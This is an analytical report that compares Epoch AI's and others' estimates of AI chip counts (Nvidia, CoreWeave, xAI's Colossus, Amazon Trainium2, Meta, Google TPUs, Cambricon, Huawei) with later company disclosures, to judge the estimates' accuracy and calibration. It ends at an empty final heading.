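Epoch's simulation varies Nvidia's overall sales mix, the installation delay and the power each Blackwell needs. It does not seem to allow for CoreWeave buying a different mix from other customers. A megawatt can run about 680 H100s or about 480 B200s, which are equivalent to 1,200 H100s. If Epoch assigned 45 megawatts, less than a tenth of what CoreWeave added that year, to B200s when that power really went to Hoppers, its total would be 23,000 H100 equivalents too high, enough to reach the edge of the interval.

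The estimate may be more likely to be too low than too high. CoreWeave says it has a record of deploying the most advanced hardware first, and it told investors that it had installed over 50,000 Grace Blackwells within weeks of getting access to the buildings. If all of the new power had gone to B200s, the total would be about 840,000. The actual power could also be higher, since the disclosed figure is "over 850 megawatts". Another 10 megawatts of B200s would add 12,000 H100-equivalents, half the distance from the estimate to the top of the interval.

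Epoch AI's own cross-check falls outside the interval. Epoch estimated that OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, has 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and the same ratio would give CoreWeave 734,000. Epoch says this figure "aligns with" its estimate, and a 6 percent difference is small for this kind of work. But if 734,000 were the true number, the interval would score 0.70, slightly worse than the 0.69 for a factor-of-two interval that contained it.

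A second cross-check uses CoreWeave's revenue. Epoch AI assumed that Hoppers rent for $2 an hour and Blackwells for $3, and that customers use them 80 percent of the time. The fleet it estimated would then have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, close to the actual $5.1 billion. For 2024, when CoreWeave disclosed its GPU count at the start and end of the year, the same assumptions give about $2.1 billion, compared with the $1.9 billion CoreWeave reported. The check was off by 12 percent even though the number of chips was known, so it can't confirm an interval of plus or minus 3 percent.

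The write-up's CoreWeave figures are also slightly inconsistent. Epoch AI says that it leaves out the chips CoreWeave had in 2022 and that CoreWeave added 44,200 GPUs in 2023 and 197,000 in 2024. That makes 241,200, but the total uses 249,000. The difference is close to the number of older cards that Epoch assumed were still in service, so Epoch probably counted those cards as full H100s. Removing them would lower the estimate by about 1 percent.

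The other inconsistency concerns chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed. Epoch puts these at 79,000 GPUs, but including them raises its estimate of CoreWeave's fleet by only about 23,000 GPUs, or 71,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch probably meant 79,000 H100-equivalents.

Including uninstalled chips, Epoch estimates that CoreWeave had 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with an interval from 811,000 to 866,000. This interval doesn't overlap with the one for installed chips, so a future disclosure could fall inside one and outside the other, depending on whether CoreWeave counts the chips it owns or only those it has running.

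Since then, CoreWeave's headline figures have again been for power capacity. CoreWeave reported more than 1 gigawatt at the end of March 2026, and The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Reports $2.58 Billion Q2 2026 Revenue Amid Infrastructure Expansion* gives 1.5 gigawatts for the end of June. The March figure mildly supports Epoch AI's forecast that CoreWeave would add 145 to 200 megawatts in the first quarter, bringing its total to between 995 and 1,050. But that was a forecast of construction, and Epoch's interval for the number of chips remains untested. A count of GPUs installed at the end of 2025 would test it. Epoch's figures imply a count between about 487,000 and 508,000, with each Blackwell package counted once.

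### The two Colossus sites

xAI's computing power is almost all at two sites near Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that they had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Its page on the first site, Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), gives 276,000, which leaves about 274,000 for Colossus 2.

Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 1 is mostly based on a breakdown of the site's chips that Musk posted on X: 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 Blackwells (equivalent to 76,000 H100s). Epoch used satellite images, permits and a disclosure from the electricity provider to help work out when the chips could run.

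That outside evidence temporarily changed the estimate. In September 2025, images showed that xAI had removed some cooling equipment while adding large cooling towers. Epoch AI cut its estimate from 276,000 to 209,000, then restored it in November, when the site was due to get more power. The chips were presumably there the whole time, so a company count from October could have shown 32 percent more computing power than Epoch's estimate, even though both covered the same chips.

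The AI company Anthropic provided a partial check in May 2026, when it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1. It described the site as having over 220,000 GPUs and more than 300 megawatts, while Epoch AI had estimated 230,000 GPUs and 340 megawatts. "Over 220,000" is only a lower bound, but if Anthropic rounded down to the nearest ten thousand, Epoch's count is at most 4.5 percent too high. The figures also suggest that Anthropic counted Blackwell packages, because counting dies would have given 260,000. However, the comparison mainly confirms what Musk had said, so it is weak evidence of how well Epoch could have counted the chips without his statements.

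SpaceX filed its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), on May 20, 2026. In an amended version, *S-1/A*, the company reports the two sites' combined power, about 1.0 gigawatt, and the number of chips it rents to Anthropic, approximately 325,000 Nvidia GPUs across both sites.

If about 225,000 of those GPUs are at Colossus 1, the other 100,000 are at Colossus 2. If the 100,000 are Blackwells, Anthropic's chips alone equal about 525,000 H100s. SpaceX was also training its next Grok model at Colossus 2, so the two sites must have had more than that. But this lower bound is for mid-2026, while Epoch's estimate of 550,000 is for the end of 2025. An estimate of 400,000 for December would also be consistent with the lower bound if xAI had installed enough chips in the spring.

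Subtracting Colossus 1's 340 megawatts from the 1.0 gigawatt leaves 660 megawatts for Colossus 2, enough for roughly 290,000 to 320,000 Blackwells. The two sites would then have had a little over a million H100-equivalents, almost twice Epoch's estimate for five months earlier. Epoch's estimate implies that Colossus 2 used about 240 megawatts in December. Either the site nearly tripled in size by May, the December estimate was too low, or SpaceX hadn't yet installed enough chips to use the full 1.0 gigawatt.

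SpaceX's spending suggests that much of the growth came after December. Its AI business spent $7.7 billion on capital expenditures in the first three months of 2026, compared with $12.7 billion in all of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 cost $12.9 billion, or $38 million per megawatt. At that price, $7.7 billion would pay for about 200 megawatts. Spending at the same rate through May would bring the total to about 340 megawatts, not far short of the 420 needed.

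The 2025 spending also doesn't suggest that Epoch's estimate was too low. By Epoch's dates and costs, the capacity that xAI switched on during 2025 would have cost about $17 billion, more than SpaceX's $12.7 billion in spending. The gap may be because xAI probably paid for some of the chips in 2024 and because outside investors own part of Colossus 2. Both explanations are guesses, so the spending can rule out only a very large error.

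### xAI and Tesla together

Omdia's 2024 table gives a combined figure of 200,000 Hopper chips for xAI and Tesla, both run by Elon Musk. If the companies' own figures could be matched to it, it might be a useful test of an outside estimation method, which Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus is not.

Tesla disclosed that it had the equivalent of 120,000 H100s for AI training at the end of September 2025. The 80,000 left after subtracting that from Omdia's 200,000 isn't a reliable count for xAI, because the dates don't match. Tesla's figure includes chips it bought in the first nine months of 2025 and any older ones it still used. Tesla also didn't explain how it converted its chips to H100-equivalents.

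The Colossus timeline shows that 80,000 is too low for xAI. Construction at the site began in April 2024 and, according to Epoch AI, 100,000 H100s were running there by early September, so xAI must have received at least that many during the year. Another 100,000 H100s and H200s were running by mid-February 2025. Since chips take weeks or months to install, xAI probably received many of these before the end of 2024.

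These facts suggest that the two companies together could have bought anywhere from 100,000 to 320,000 Hoppers in 2024. The total is 100,000 if xAI received 100,000 that year and Tesla none. It is 320,000 if xAI received all 200,000 and everything Tesla had in September 2025 was Hoppers bought in 2024. Omdia's log error could therefore be anything from −0.47 to +0.69.

Omdia's figure exactly matches a middle case in which xAI received 150,000 Hoppers in 2024 and Tesla received 50,000. But many other combinations are possible, so the match means little. If half of xAI's second 100,000 arrived in 2024 and Tesla bought 100,000, Omdia's figure would be 20 percent too low. To narrow the range, researchers would need to know how many Hoppers Tesla bought in 2024 and when xAI's second batch was delivered.

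## Chips not made by Nvidia: Amazon, Google, Meta and Chinese makers

Every comparison so far has had a weakness. Epoch AI knew Nvidia's totals before it published its estimates, Omdia may have counted only nine months of 2024, and Meta announced a plan instead of a count. Amazon's Trainium2 provides the cleanest check. In early January 2026, You and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million of these chips, and four weeks later Amazon reported 1.4 million.

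The estimate was therefore 79 percent too high, a log error of +0.58. Epoch AI's log errors were +0.07 for Nvidia's Hopper chips and −0.17 for its Blackwell chips.

### What Amazon counted

Amazon (2026) wrote in its February 5 results that the chips had "landed", and on the earnings call it put the number at "over 1.4 million", according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*. That is only a lower bound, but Amazon was boasting about its fastest chip launch ever and was unlikely to describe 2.5 million chips as "over 1.4 million". Even if the true number was just under 1.5 million, the estimate of 2.5 million was 67 percent too high.

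"Landed" is vaguer. If it means running, Amazon also had some chips it had received but not yet switched on. But it would have needed 1.1 million of those to reach 2.5 million in total, which is almost six months of deliveries at the pace in Epoch AI's January table. The date is a smaller problem. Amazon's count was probably current on February 5, five weeks after the estimate's period ended. Epoch AI suggests error bars of about 10 percent for these two problems.

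daily.dev's *An exclusive tour of Amazon's Trainium lab*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, gives 1.4 million chips as the total for three generations of Trainium. This conflicts with Amazon's own results, which mention only Trainium2 and are the better source. If the summary were right, the Trainium2 estimate would be even further off.

### From two data centers to 2.5 million

You et al. estimated the total number of Trainium2 chips from two sites that Amazon had built for Anthropic, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Canton, Mississippi. They expected New Carlisle to have 1 million of the chips by January 9 and put about 300,000 at Canton. They judged that the two sites had about half of all Trainium2s, which implies a total of 2.6 million, and they settled on 2.5 million.

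That half combines two separate shares, because the sites hold only some of Anthropic's chips and Anthropic rents only some of Amazon's:

*all Trainium2s = chips at the two sites ÷ sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2s ÷ Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s*

The January estimate didn't separate the two, but it cited evidence about the first. SemiAnalysis had estimated that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in early 2025, mostly before these sites opened, was about 15 percent of its capacity at the end of the year. The two sites would then hold at most 85 percent of Anthropic's chips. Dividing 1.3 million by 0.85 gives 1.53 million chips for Anthropic, or 61 percent of 2.5 million.

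Amazon had only 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, so Anthropic can't have been renting 1.53 million. Even if Anthropic rented all of them, the two sites could have held no more than 1.19 million. The count at the sites was therefore probably too high, whatever Anthropic's share was, unless much of Anthropic's early capacity consisted of older Trainium1 chips. Epoch AI thinks this is conceivable but has seen no reports of it.

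### Where the million chips were

The weakest input was the figure of a million chips at New Carlisle. You et al. cited Amazon's statement that a million would be online by the end of 2025. They acknowledged that nobody had confirmed this, but thought Amazon had very likely bought the chips for that site.

Two press reports from October 2025 disagree about where the million chips were supposed to be, though neither put them all in Indiana. Osipov (2025), in *Amazon has leased a million AI chips to Anthropic*, wrote that Anthropic would use them both at Project Rainier, Amazon's name for the Anthropic cluster, and elsewhere. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, placed them all in Rainier but described Rainier as spanning three states.

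Other sources make the January reading more understandable, although they describe what Amazon was building toward, and the estimate required the number of chips already there. PPC Land quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, on the difficulty of building a cluster with "500,000 plus chips going to 1 million". SemiAnalysis expected the largest campus to hold just under a million Trainium2s.

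New Carlisle had nearly 500,000 chips in October and would have needed another 500,000 by January 9 to meet the target. At the pace in Epoch AI's January table, Amazon would have received only about 450,000 Trainium2s for all its data centers in those ten weeks. It could have met the target only by using chips it had stockpiled earlier.

The size of this mistake depends on how many chips the two sites really had. Log errors add, so the total error of +0.58 is the error in the site count plus the error from assuming that the sites held about half of all Trainium2s.

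| Chips at the two sites | Where the number comes from | Share of Amazon's 1.4 million | Part of the error due to the site count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | January estimate | 93% | None |
| 1.03 million | Epoch AI's later estimate | 74% | About 40% |
| 850,000 | 85% of the million chips planned for Anthropic | 61% | About 73% |
| 500,000 | Amazon's figure for Project Rainier | 36% | More than all of it |

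The third row seems the most plausible. It fits Osipov's account, and daily.dev also reports that Anthropic's Claude models run on over a million Trainium2s. If so, "about half" was a decent guess, and most of the error came from the site count.

The last row is doubtful. Amazon reported 500,000 or more chips for Project Rainier in its February results, but it used nearly the same number in another 2026 announcement, so it may have been repeating an old figure. Epoch AI also notes that Amazon often uses the name Rainier for New Carlisle alone, so the 500,000 may leave out Canton.

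Other evidence from January pointed to a lower total. Amazon had said that its Trainium2 rental revenue grew 150 percent in the third quarter of 2025, just after the two sites came online. If the sites caused all of that growth, they accounted for 60 percent of the rented chips. You and your colleagues had estimated that the sites held 750,000 chips by June, which would leave 500,000 elsewhere. Adding those to the 1.3 million at the sites in January gives 1.8 million. With the later site count of 1.03 million, the total would be about 1.5 million, close to Amazon's figure.

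This calculation assumes that all the chips earn the same rent, and it leaves out any that Amazon uses itself. You et al. concluded that the sites held over half of the rented chips, and noted that the share might since have grown. They may have kept their estimate near half because they overestimated Amazon's own use and older deployments.

### A range that missed and one that came later

The January documentation gives 2 to 3 million as a "plausible range", without a probability. Amazon's count would have to be 43 percent higher to reach the bottom of that range. If the range was meant as a 90 percent interval, its interval score is about 7.5, compared with 0.69 for an interval that spans a factor of two and contains the true number. If it was meant as a 50 percent interval, the miss is less serious and the score is 1.8. Its authors wrote that they were "relatively confident" of a total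 above 2 million, which suggests the count would have surprised them under either reading.

After Amazon's disclosure, Epoch AI published a revised model with separate estimates for the share of Anthropic's chips at New Carlisle and Canton (70 to 85 percent) and the share of all Trainium2s that go to Anthropic (60 to 90 percent). It puts 714,000 chips at New Carlisle and 320,000 at Canton. The middle values give a total of about 1.8 million Trainium2s. Epoch AI's simulation gives 1.9 million, with a 90 percent interval from 1.3 to 2.7 million.

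That interval contains 1.4 million, but it doesn't count as a hit, because the researchers already knew Amazon's number. They say they based the model on other evidence. The central estimate is 36 percent too high, so they clearly didn't tune it to match. Still, nobody can tell whether they would have chosen such wide ranges for the shares, or lowered the count for New Carlisle, if Amazon had not disclosed its number.

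Epoch AI's revised delivery dates suggest that its site counts may still be too high. It now estimates that Amazon had received about 300,000 Trainium2s by the end of 2024 and another 450,000 by the middle of 2025. The total of 750,000 equals the number Epoch AI places at New Carlisle and Canton by then, which would leave none for Amazon's other data centers.

The mistake had a modest effect on Epoch AI's estimate of the world's total computing power. The extra 1.1 million chips are equivalent to about 740,000 H100s, or 5 percent of the 15 million total that The Decoder reported when the database came out.

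### A forecast that came closer

Morgan Stanley's estimate was more accurate than the one in Epoch AI's January table, though it came eleven months earlier. In February 2025 the bank forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. A chart by SemiAnalysis suggests that Amazon's suppliers packaged about four times as many Trainium2s in 2025 as in 2024. Splitting Amazon's 1.4 million between the two years in that ratio gives 1.12 million for 2025, 2 percent more than the forecast. Epoch AI's table has 2 million.

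The dates suit this comparison because chips are packaged about two months before delivery, so those delivered by February 5 would be roughly those packaged by early December. But the 2 percent is less precise than it looks, because Epoch AI got the ratio by measuring the bars in an image of the chart.

Morgan Stanley's figure of 1.1 million Trainium2 chips is safer to test than 1.4 million, the top of its published range. You et al. explain that the higher figure assumes TSMC used the wafers (discs of silicon) meant for the newer Trainium3 to make Trainium2s instead. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* (2025) gives the bank's forecast as 30,000 wafers for Trainium2 and 16,000 for Trainium3. At 1.1 million chips from 30,000 wafers, each wafer yields about 37 chips, so another 16,000 wafers would add nearly 600,000 chips, not the 300,000 that separate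 the two figures. The two accounts may come from different versions of the forecast.

You et al. had seen the forecast but wrote that it "now looks like an underestimate", because they believed that two sites alone already had 1.3 million chips. They still used the forecast as evidence against a total of 4 million or more. In hindsight, the conflict between the forecast and the site count was a sign that one of them was badly wrong.

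### Omdia's 1.5 million Meta chips

Omdia's 2024 estimates also covered chips that the largest companies design for themselves. It estimated 1.5 million each for Google and Meta and 1.3 million for Amazon.

In March 2026, Meta announced that it was using "hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips" for inference, the running of trained models, on ordinary content and ads (Meta 2026). It also wrote in a technical post that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" in production. The phrase is vague, but it ordinarily means less than a million, so Omdia's estimate of 1.5 million was too high. If Meta had just under a million, Omdia was 50 percent too high, a log error of +0.41. If Meta had 500,000, Omdia was too high by a factor of three. Meta's figure also includes chips it deployed in 2025 and early 2026, so the number for 2024 must have been lower still.

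Meta's spending also suggests that Omdia's count of 1.5 million MTIA chips is too high. Meta reported paying Broadcom about $987 million in 2024. Even if all of that went to MTIA chips, 1.5 million of them would have cost only $658 each. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v4i, an older chip also made for inference, costs between $1,700 and $3,200. At those prices, Meta's money would have bought 310,000 to 580,000 chips. MTIA chips may be cheaper than TPUs, but they would have to be much cheaper for Omdia's count to be right.

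Omdia may have counted something else, such as other chips that Meta designs or chips at the factory. The error matters more for chip counts than for estimates of computing power. Epoch AI thinks most of Meta's chips were older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power, and it leaves them out of its totals.

Omdia's figure for Amazon, 1.3 million chips in 2024, is harder to test. SemiAnalysis's chart implies that Amazon's suppliers made about 200,000 older Trainium and Inferentia chips that year. Adding the 300,000 Trainium2s that Epoch AI now assigns to 2024 gives a total of about 500,000, well under half of Omdia's figure. Amazon hasn't given a count of the older chips that would show which total is closer. It used 80,000 Trainium1s to run its shopping chatbot, Rufus, in the summer of 2024, which is consistent with either total.

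### Google's uncounted TPUs

Google does not disclose TPU volumes, according to Epoch AI, and Omdia (2024) described Google's purchases as "typically kept under wraps". Epoch AI takes information about revenue and profit margins from Broadcom's earnings calls, including one in early 2026, but no chip count. Broadcom could publish a count in a filing. Anthropic, to which Google and Broadcom planned to sell TPUs directly, could also publish one, but it would cover only part of the total.

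For now, TPU estimates can only be compared with each other. Epoch AI's January table gives 2.19 million TPUs for 2024, 46 percent more than Omdia's estimate of 1.5 million. If the errors in the table's rows all go in the same direction, its interval is 1.44 to 3.10 million, which just includes Omdia's estimate. If the errors are unrelated, the interval starts at about 1.9 million and excludes Omdia's estimate.

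Much of the difference may come from how much each assumed Google had spent. Omdia's existing estimate was close to $6 billion for the year, while Epoch AI's counts and prices imply $7.9 billion. At Epoch AI's average price of about $3,600 per chip, $6 billion would buy 1.65 million TPUs.

Omdia may also have stopped counting in September, which would explain its low total for Nvidia's four largest cloud customers. Epoch AI's figures for the first three quarters of 2024 add up to 1.58 million TPUs, only 5 percent above Omdia's, which mildly supports the idea that Omdia counted only nine months. But if it did, its estimate for Meta's own chips would be even harder to defend, because it would imply a full-year total well above 1.5 million.

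### A revision of 36 percent

Epoch AI revised its estimates in late January, following advice from experts. It moved Google's switch to newer TPUs earlier and raised their combined computing power by 36 percent. There is no disclosure to check either version against, so it is unclear which was closer to the truth.

The number of chips rose only 5 percent because newer TPUs cost more but deliver far more computing power per dollar. At Epoch AI's prices, $1 billion buys about 370,000 of the older TPU v5e, equal to 73,000 H100s. The same money buys 246,000 of the newer v6e, a third fewer chips, but they equal 229,000 H100s, about three times the computing power. Epoch AI also lowered its estimate of Broadcom's profit margin, which lowered the estimated price of each chip and increased the count.

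The revision was large compared with the stated uncertainty. The January 28 table, which includes the change, puts the total computing power of Google's TPUs at 3.1 million H100-equivalents. The version Epoch AI had published three weeks earlier would have given about 2.3 million. That is barely inside the widest interval the new table allows, which starts at 2.2 million. If the errors in the rows partly cancel, the interval is narrower and the earlier figure falls outside it.

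Prices could cause another large revision. One research firm's prices for three older TPUs closely match Epoch AI's, but it priced the new TPU v7 at $8,000, compared with Epoch AI's $12,000. The difference hardly affected the count for 2025, because Google had received few v7s that year. It could matter more in 2026, when Epoch AI expected Google to buy the v7 on a large scale, because the same spending would buy 50 percent more of them at the lower price.

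Epoch AI ranks Google as the largest owner of AI computing power at the end of 2025, ahead of Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. That ranking depends on estimates of Google's TPU capacity.

### Cambricon's annual report

Cambricon publishes a better count than any of the American companies. Its 2025 annual report lists 117,436 units sold. Epoch AI counts about 110,200 of them as the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's main data center chip, and the rest as small chips for edge devices (equipment outside data centers, such as cameras).

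Using the growth rates in the report, Epoch AI calculated that Cambricon sold 38,943 units in 2024 and produced 25,042. It treated the 25,042 as Siyuan 590s and the other 13,901 as edge chips. This split is a little uncertain because both totals cover all of Cambricon's products, so the 13,901 may just be chips that Cambricon made in earlier years and sold in 2024.

Epoch AI's edge chip price of 471 yuan (about $65) depends on that figure of 13,901. If edge chips instead sold for 200 yuan, Cambricon would have sold about 17,000 of them in 2025 and 100,500 Siyuan 590s. The number of 590s can't exceed the total of 117,436, so Epoch AI's count of 590s is at most 6 percent too low. It is unlikely to be more than about 10 percent too high.

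Outside estimates for 2024, including one from the research firm IDC, put Siyuan 590 shipments at 25,000 to 26,000. Cambricon's production figure for that year, 25,042, falls within this range, but the comparison assumes that everything it produced was a 590. The estimates also may not be independent of that figure, since Cambricon's 2024 report may already have disclosed it.

Forecasts for 2025 from banks and research firms can't be compared with the count unless their figures and dates are known. Epoch AI used Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and SemiAnalysis as well as IDC to corroborate its figures, but its methodology doesn't include their numbers for 2025 or the dates they made them.

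The revenue-based method can be tested on Cambricon because the actual number of chips is known. Cambricon's data center business brought in 6.48 billion yuan in 2025, and reports that September put the market price of a Siyuan 590 at 60,000 to 80,000 yuan. Dividing the revenue by those prices gives 81,000 to 108,000 chips, which is 27 to 2 percent below the actual number. Large customers probably paid less than the market price. Using the 2024 average price of about 46,600 yuan would instead give 139,000 chips, 26 percent too many, because prices rose after the United States banned exports of Nvidia's H20.

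Cambricon's computing power is less certain than its chip count. Epoch AI counts a Siyuan 590 as 0.26 of an H100, based on a reported speed of 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Other reports give a 16-bit speed of 345 trillion. Doubling that to estimate the 8-bit speed, as Epoch AI does for one of Huawei's chips, would raise the figure to 0.35 of an H100. The same number of chips would then provide about a third more computing power.

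Bloomberg reports that Cambricon aims to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026, more than four times its 2025 sales. If Cambricon's next annual report also gives units sold, we could check any forecasts that analysts have already published against that figure.

### Huawei's estimates and the lack of a count

Huawei adds far more to China's supply of computing power than Cambricon does. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2025 chips equal 530,000 H100s, compared with about 29,000 for Cambricon's. Huawei's two main AI chips are the Ascend 910B and the more powerful 910C. Published estimates for these chips differ widely.

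| Source | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 450,000 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs | 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs |
| Bernstein | 450,000 910Bs | 350,000 of each |
| 36kr | 400,000 910Bs | |
| Financial Times | 200,000 910Bs | |
| Bloomberg | | 300,000 910Cs |
| US Commerce Department | | 200,000 in total |
| Epoch AI | 400,000 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs | 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs |

The highest estimate of total chips for 2025 is four times the lowest, and the estimates also differ on the mix of chip models. SemiAnalysis estimates 15 percent more chips than Bernstein for 2025, but about 43 percent more computing power, because so many of the chips it counts are 910Cs. Epoch AI sided with SemiAnalysis, whose work it found more detailed.

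Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department's figure may cover only chips made entirely within China. If so, 200,000 and 800,000 could both be right, because Huawei had also been using silicon from TSMC and imported memory until the United States tightened its export controls. But that explanation is a guess, and it doesn't account for the low figure that the Financial Times gave for 2024.

Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for Huawei in 2025 is 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents. The top is only 1.38 times the bottom, about the same ratio as in the widest Blackwell interval, which did not contain Nvidia's total. Bernstein's estimate converts to roughly 390,000, well below Epoch AI's range. Analysts disagree so much that Epoch AI's warning about its Huawei ranges matters more than the interval.

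Huawei disclosed none of these figures. Unlike Cambricon, it isn't listed on a stock exchange, so it has no annual report to shareholders in which a regulator could require a count. Epoch AI also has no revenue-based model for Huawei's chips and relies on the same analysts whose estimates need checking. Three of the four figures for 2024 are close together, but those analysts may have shared sources. A useful disclosure would have to separate the 910B from the 910C and show whether the count includes chips with silicon from TSMC. If the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 were the full total and all of the chips were 910Cs, Huawei's output would equal about 150,000 H100s, compared with 550,000 by SemiAnalysis's count.

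## What the whole record shows about calibration and shared direction

The checks on Nvidia, the large buyers and the makers of other chips give thirteen pairs, each matching an outside estimate with a company's own figure. The estimator clearly published first in only five of them. The table's ranges for Hopper and Blackwell run from the sum of the low ends of Epoch AI's quarterly intervals to the sum of the high ends, which is the widest reading of its January data.

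| Estimator and date | Method | Chips | Estimate (range) | Company's figure | Type of figure | Log error | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Jan 2026 | Revenue | Nvidia Hoppers to Oct 2025 | 4.31M (3.64–5.09M) | 4M | Keynote, rounded | +0.07 | No |
| Epoch AI, Jan 2026 | Revenue | Nvidia Blackwell packages to Oct 2025 | 2.54M (2.17–2.97M) | 3M | Keynote, rounded | −0.17 | No |
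| Public forecast, Nov 2024 | Forecast | Blackwell packages, 2025 | 5M | 3.5M | Extrapolated from keynote | +0.36 | Yes |
| Omdia, Dec 2024 | Customers | Hoppers bought by four cloud companies, 2024 | 975,000 | 1.3M | Slide, rounded | −0.29 | Yes |
| Omdia, Dec 2024 | Customers | Meta's Hoppers, end of 2024 | 374,000 | 350,000 | Plan | +0.07 | No |
| Omdia, Dec 2024 | Customers | Hoppers bought by xAI and Tesla, 2024 | 200,000 | 100,000–320,000 | Pieced together | −0.47 to +0.69 | Partly |
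| Epoch AI, Apr 2026 | Power | CoreWeave's GPUs, end of 2024 | 248,000 | 250,000 | Filing | −0.01 | No |
| Epoch AI, Nov 2025 | Site | GPUs at Colossus 1 | 230,000 | Over 220,000 | Lower bound | Up to +0.04 | No |
| Epoch AI, Apr 2026 | Site | Colossus 2 in H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 274,000 | 278,000 | Filing, converted | −0.01 | Doubtful |
| You and colleagues, Jan 2026 | Site, scaled up | Amazon's Trainium2s | 2.5M (2–3M) | Over 1.4M | Earnings, lower bound | +0.58 | Yes |
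| Morgan Stanley, Feb 2025 | Forecast | Trainium2s made in 2025 | 1.1M (1.1–1.4M) | 1.12M | Earnings, split by year | −0.02 | Yes |
| Omdia, 2024 | Customers | Meta's MTIA chips | 1.5M | Under 1M | Vague | +0.41 or more | Yes |
| IDC and others | Not stated | Cambricon's Siyuan 590s, 2024 | 25,000–26,000 | 25,042 | Filing, worked back | 0.00 to +0.04 | Doubtful |

Omdia's estimate for Meta fails the independence test because Omdia could have used Meta's plan, which Zuckerberg had announced eleven months before Omdia published its 2024 figures.

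The Colossus 2 figure comes from a GPU count that Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) quotes from SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The site's first cluster had about 110,000 GB200 processors and used about 210 megawatts. That is about 1,900 watts per processor, which fits one Blackwell package and its share of the server, so SpaceX was presumably counting packages. Epoch AI dates the cluster to October 2025 and converts it to 278,000 H100-equivalents. The group's ownership estimates imply about 274,000, using a methodology first written a month before the filing. The close match is less impressive than it would be for a blind estimate, because Musk had already posted about the site's chips and Epoch AI may have updated its figure after the filing.

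### Were the intervals wide enough?

Nobody can yet say whether the estimates are well calibrated, because no pair of estimate and disclosure passes a strict test, which requires an estimate that predates the disclosure and gives a range with a stated probability. Epoch AI's Nvidia intervals have a stated probability but aren't independent. The independent Trainium2 ranges from Morgan Stanley and You et al. have no stated probability.

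One of the two Trainium2 ranges hit and the other missed, so coverage was 50 percent, compared with the 90 percent expected if both were meant as 90 percent intervals. The exact 95 percent interval for the true coverage runs from 1 to 99 percent, so this result rules out almost nothing. Morgan Stanley's hit is also uncertain, because it depends on the four-to-one ratio of 2025 to 2024 production in SemiAnalysis's chart. If the ratio was actually 3.6, Morgan Stanley's range missed too.

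Including the two Nvidia totals gives two hits in four, and the interval for the true coverage is still 7 to 93 percent. If all four ranges were independent 90 percent intervals, a calibrated analyst would miss two or more only 5 percent of the time, and an analyst with a true coverage of 70 percent would be about five times as likely as the calibrated one to miss exactly two. That would be decent evidence of overconfidence, but none of the four ranges is known to be both independent of the others and a 90 percent interval.

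The size of a miss can be more informative than the number of misses. If the range of 2 to 3 million Trainium2s was a 90 percent interval from a bell curve on the log scale, the chance that the true number would be 1.4 million or lower was about 1 in 350,000. If it was a 50 percent interval, the chance was about 1 in 30. Epoch AI's usual interval, a factor of 1.5 either way, would also have excluded 1.4 million, because its lower end would have been 1.67 million.

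The Blackwell miss was much smaller, with Nvidia's total only 1 percent above the top of the widest interval. It still counts against the interval because the researchers missed even though they already knew the total.

The miss may also be larger than 15 percent, because press accounts differ on the period that Huang's 6 million Blackwell dies covered. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025) gives it as the past four quarters, which would include nearly every Blackwell sold. CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) gives it as "so far this year", which would exclude the 201,000 packages that Epoch AI assigns to 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for that period would then be 2.34 million, or 22 percent too low. However, CRN isn't a very reliable guide to the numbers, since it also reports that Nvidia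 sold four billion Hoppers.

The evidence therefore leans toward the intervals being too narrow, but it consists of two misses by one research group, Epoch AI. The group did know which of its estimates were weak. It wrote that it had the most confidence in its Nvidia estimates and the least in its Trainium estimates, and the Trainium error was more than three times as large as either Nvidia error. In its warning, it also called the large Trainium data centers "a robust floor on volumes", and Amazon's total was just above the 1.3 million chips estimated for those sites.

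### What single figures can show

Most of the estimates in the table have no range, but they do show how large errors tend to be.

For the five independent pairs, the median absolute log error is 0.36, so a typical estimate was off by 43 percent. In the seven other pairs with a usable error, the estimator knew or may have known the answer. Their median error is only 4.5 percent, which makes those estimates look about ten times as accurate.

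Part of this difference arises because two of the independent estimates are forecasts, which are harder to get right, and because the non-independent ones include sites where companies had published much of the relevant information. But even without the forecasts, the three remaining independent estimates have errors of 0.29, 0.41 and 0.58, all larger than any of the seven non-independent errors. Judging these methods by how well they reproduce known totals would greatly overstate the accuracy they have shown when the total was unknown.

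As a rough test of how wide a range each single figure would need, suppose the five independent estimators had each allowed a factor of 1.5 either way. Three of the ranges would have contained the company's figure. The Trainium2 range would have missed clearly. Omdia's range for Meta's MTIA chips would have missed narrowly, since it would have started at exactly 1 million, just above any number that Meta could reasonably call "hundreds of thousands". Three in five is again consistent with true coverage anywhere from 15 to 95 percent. This test also can't show whether Omdia or Morgan Stanley was overconfident, because nobody knows what ranges they would have chosen.

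### Epoch AI's assessment of its own accuracy

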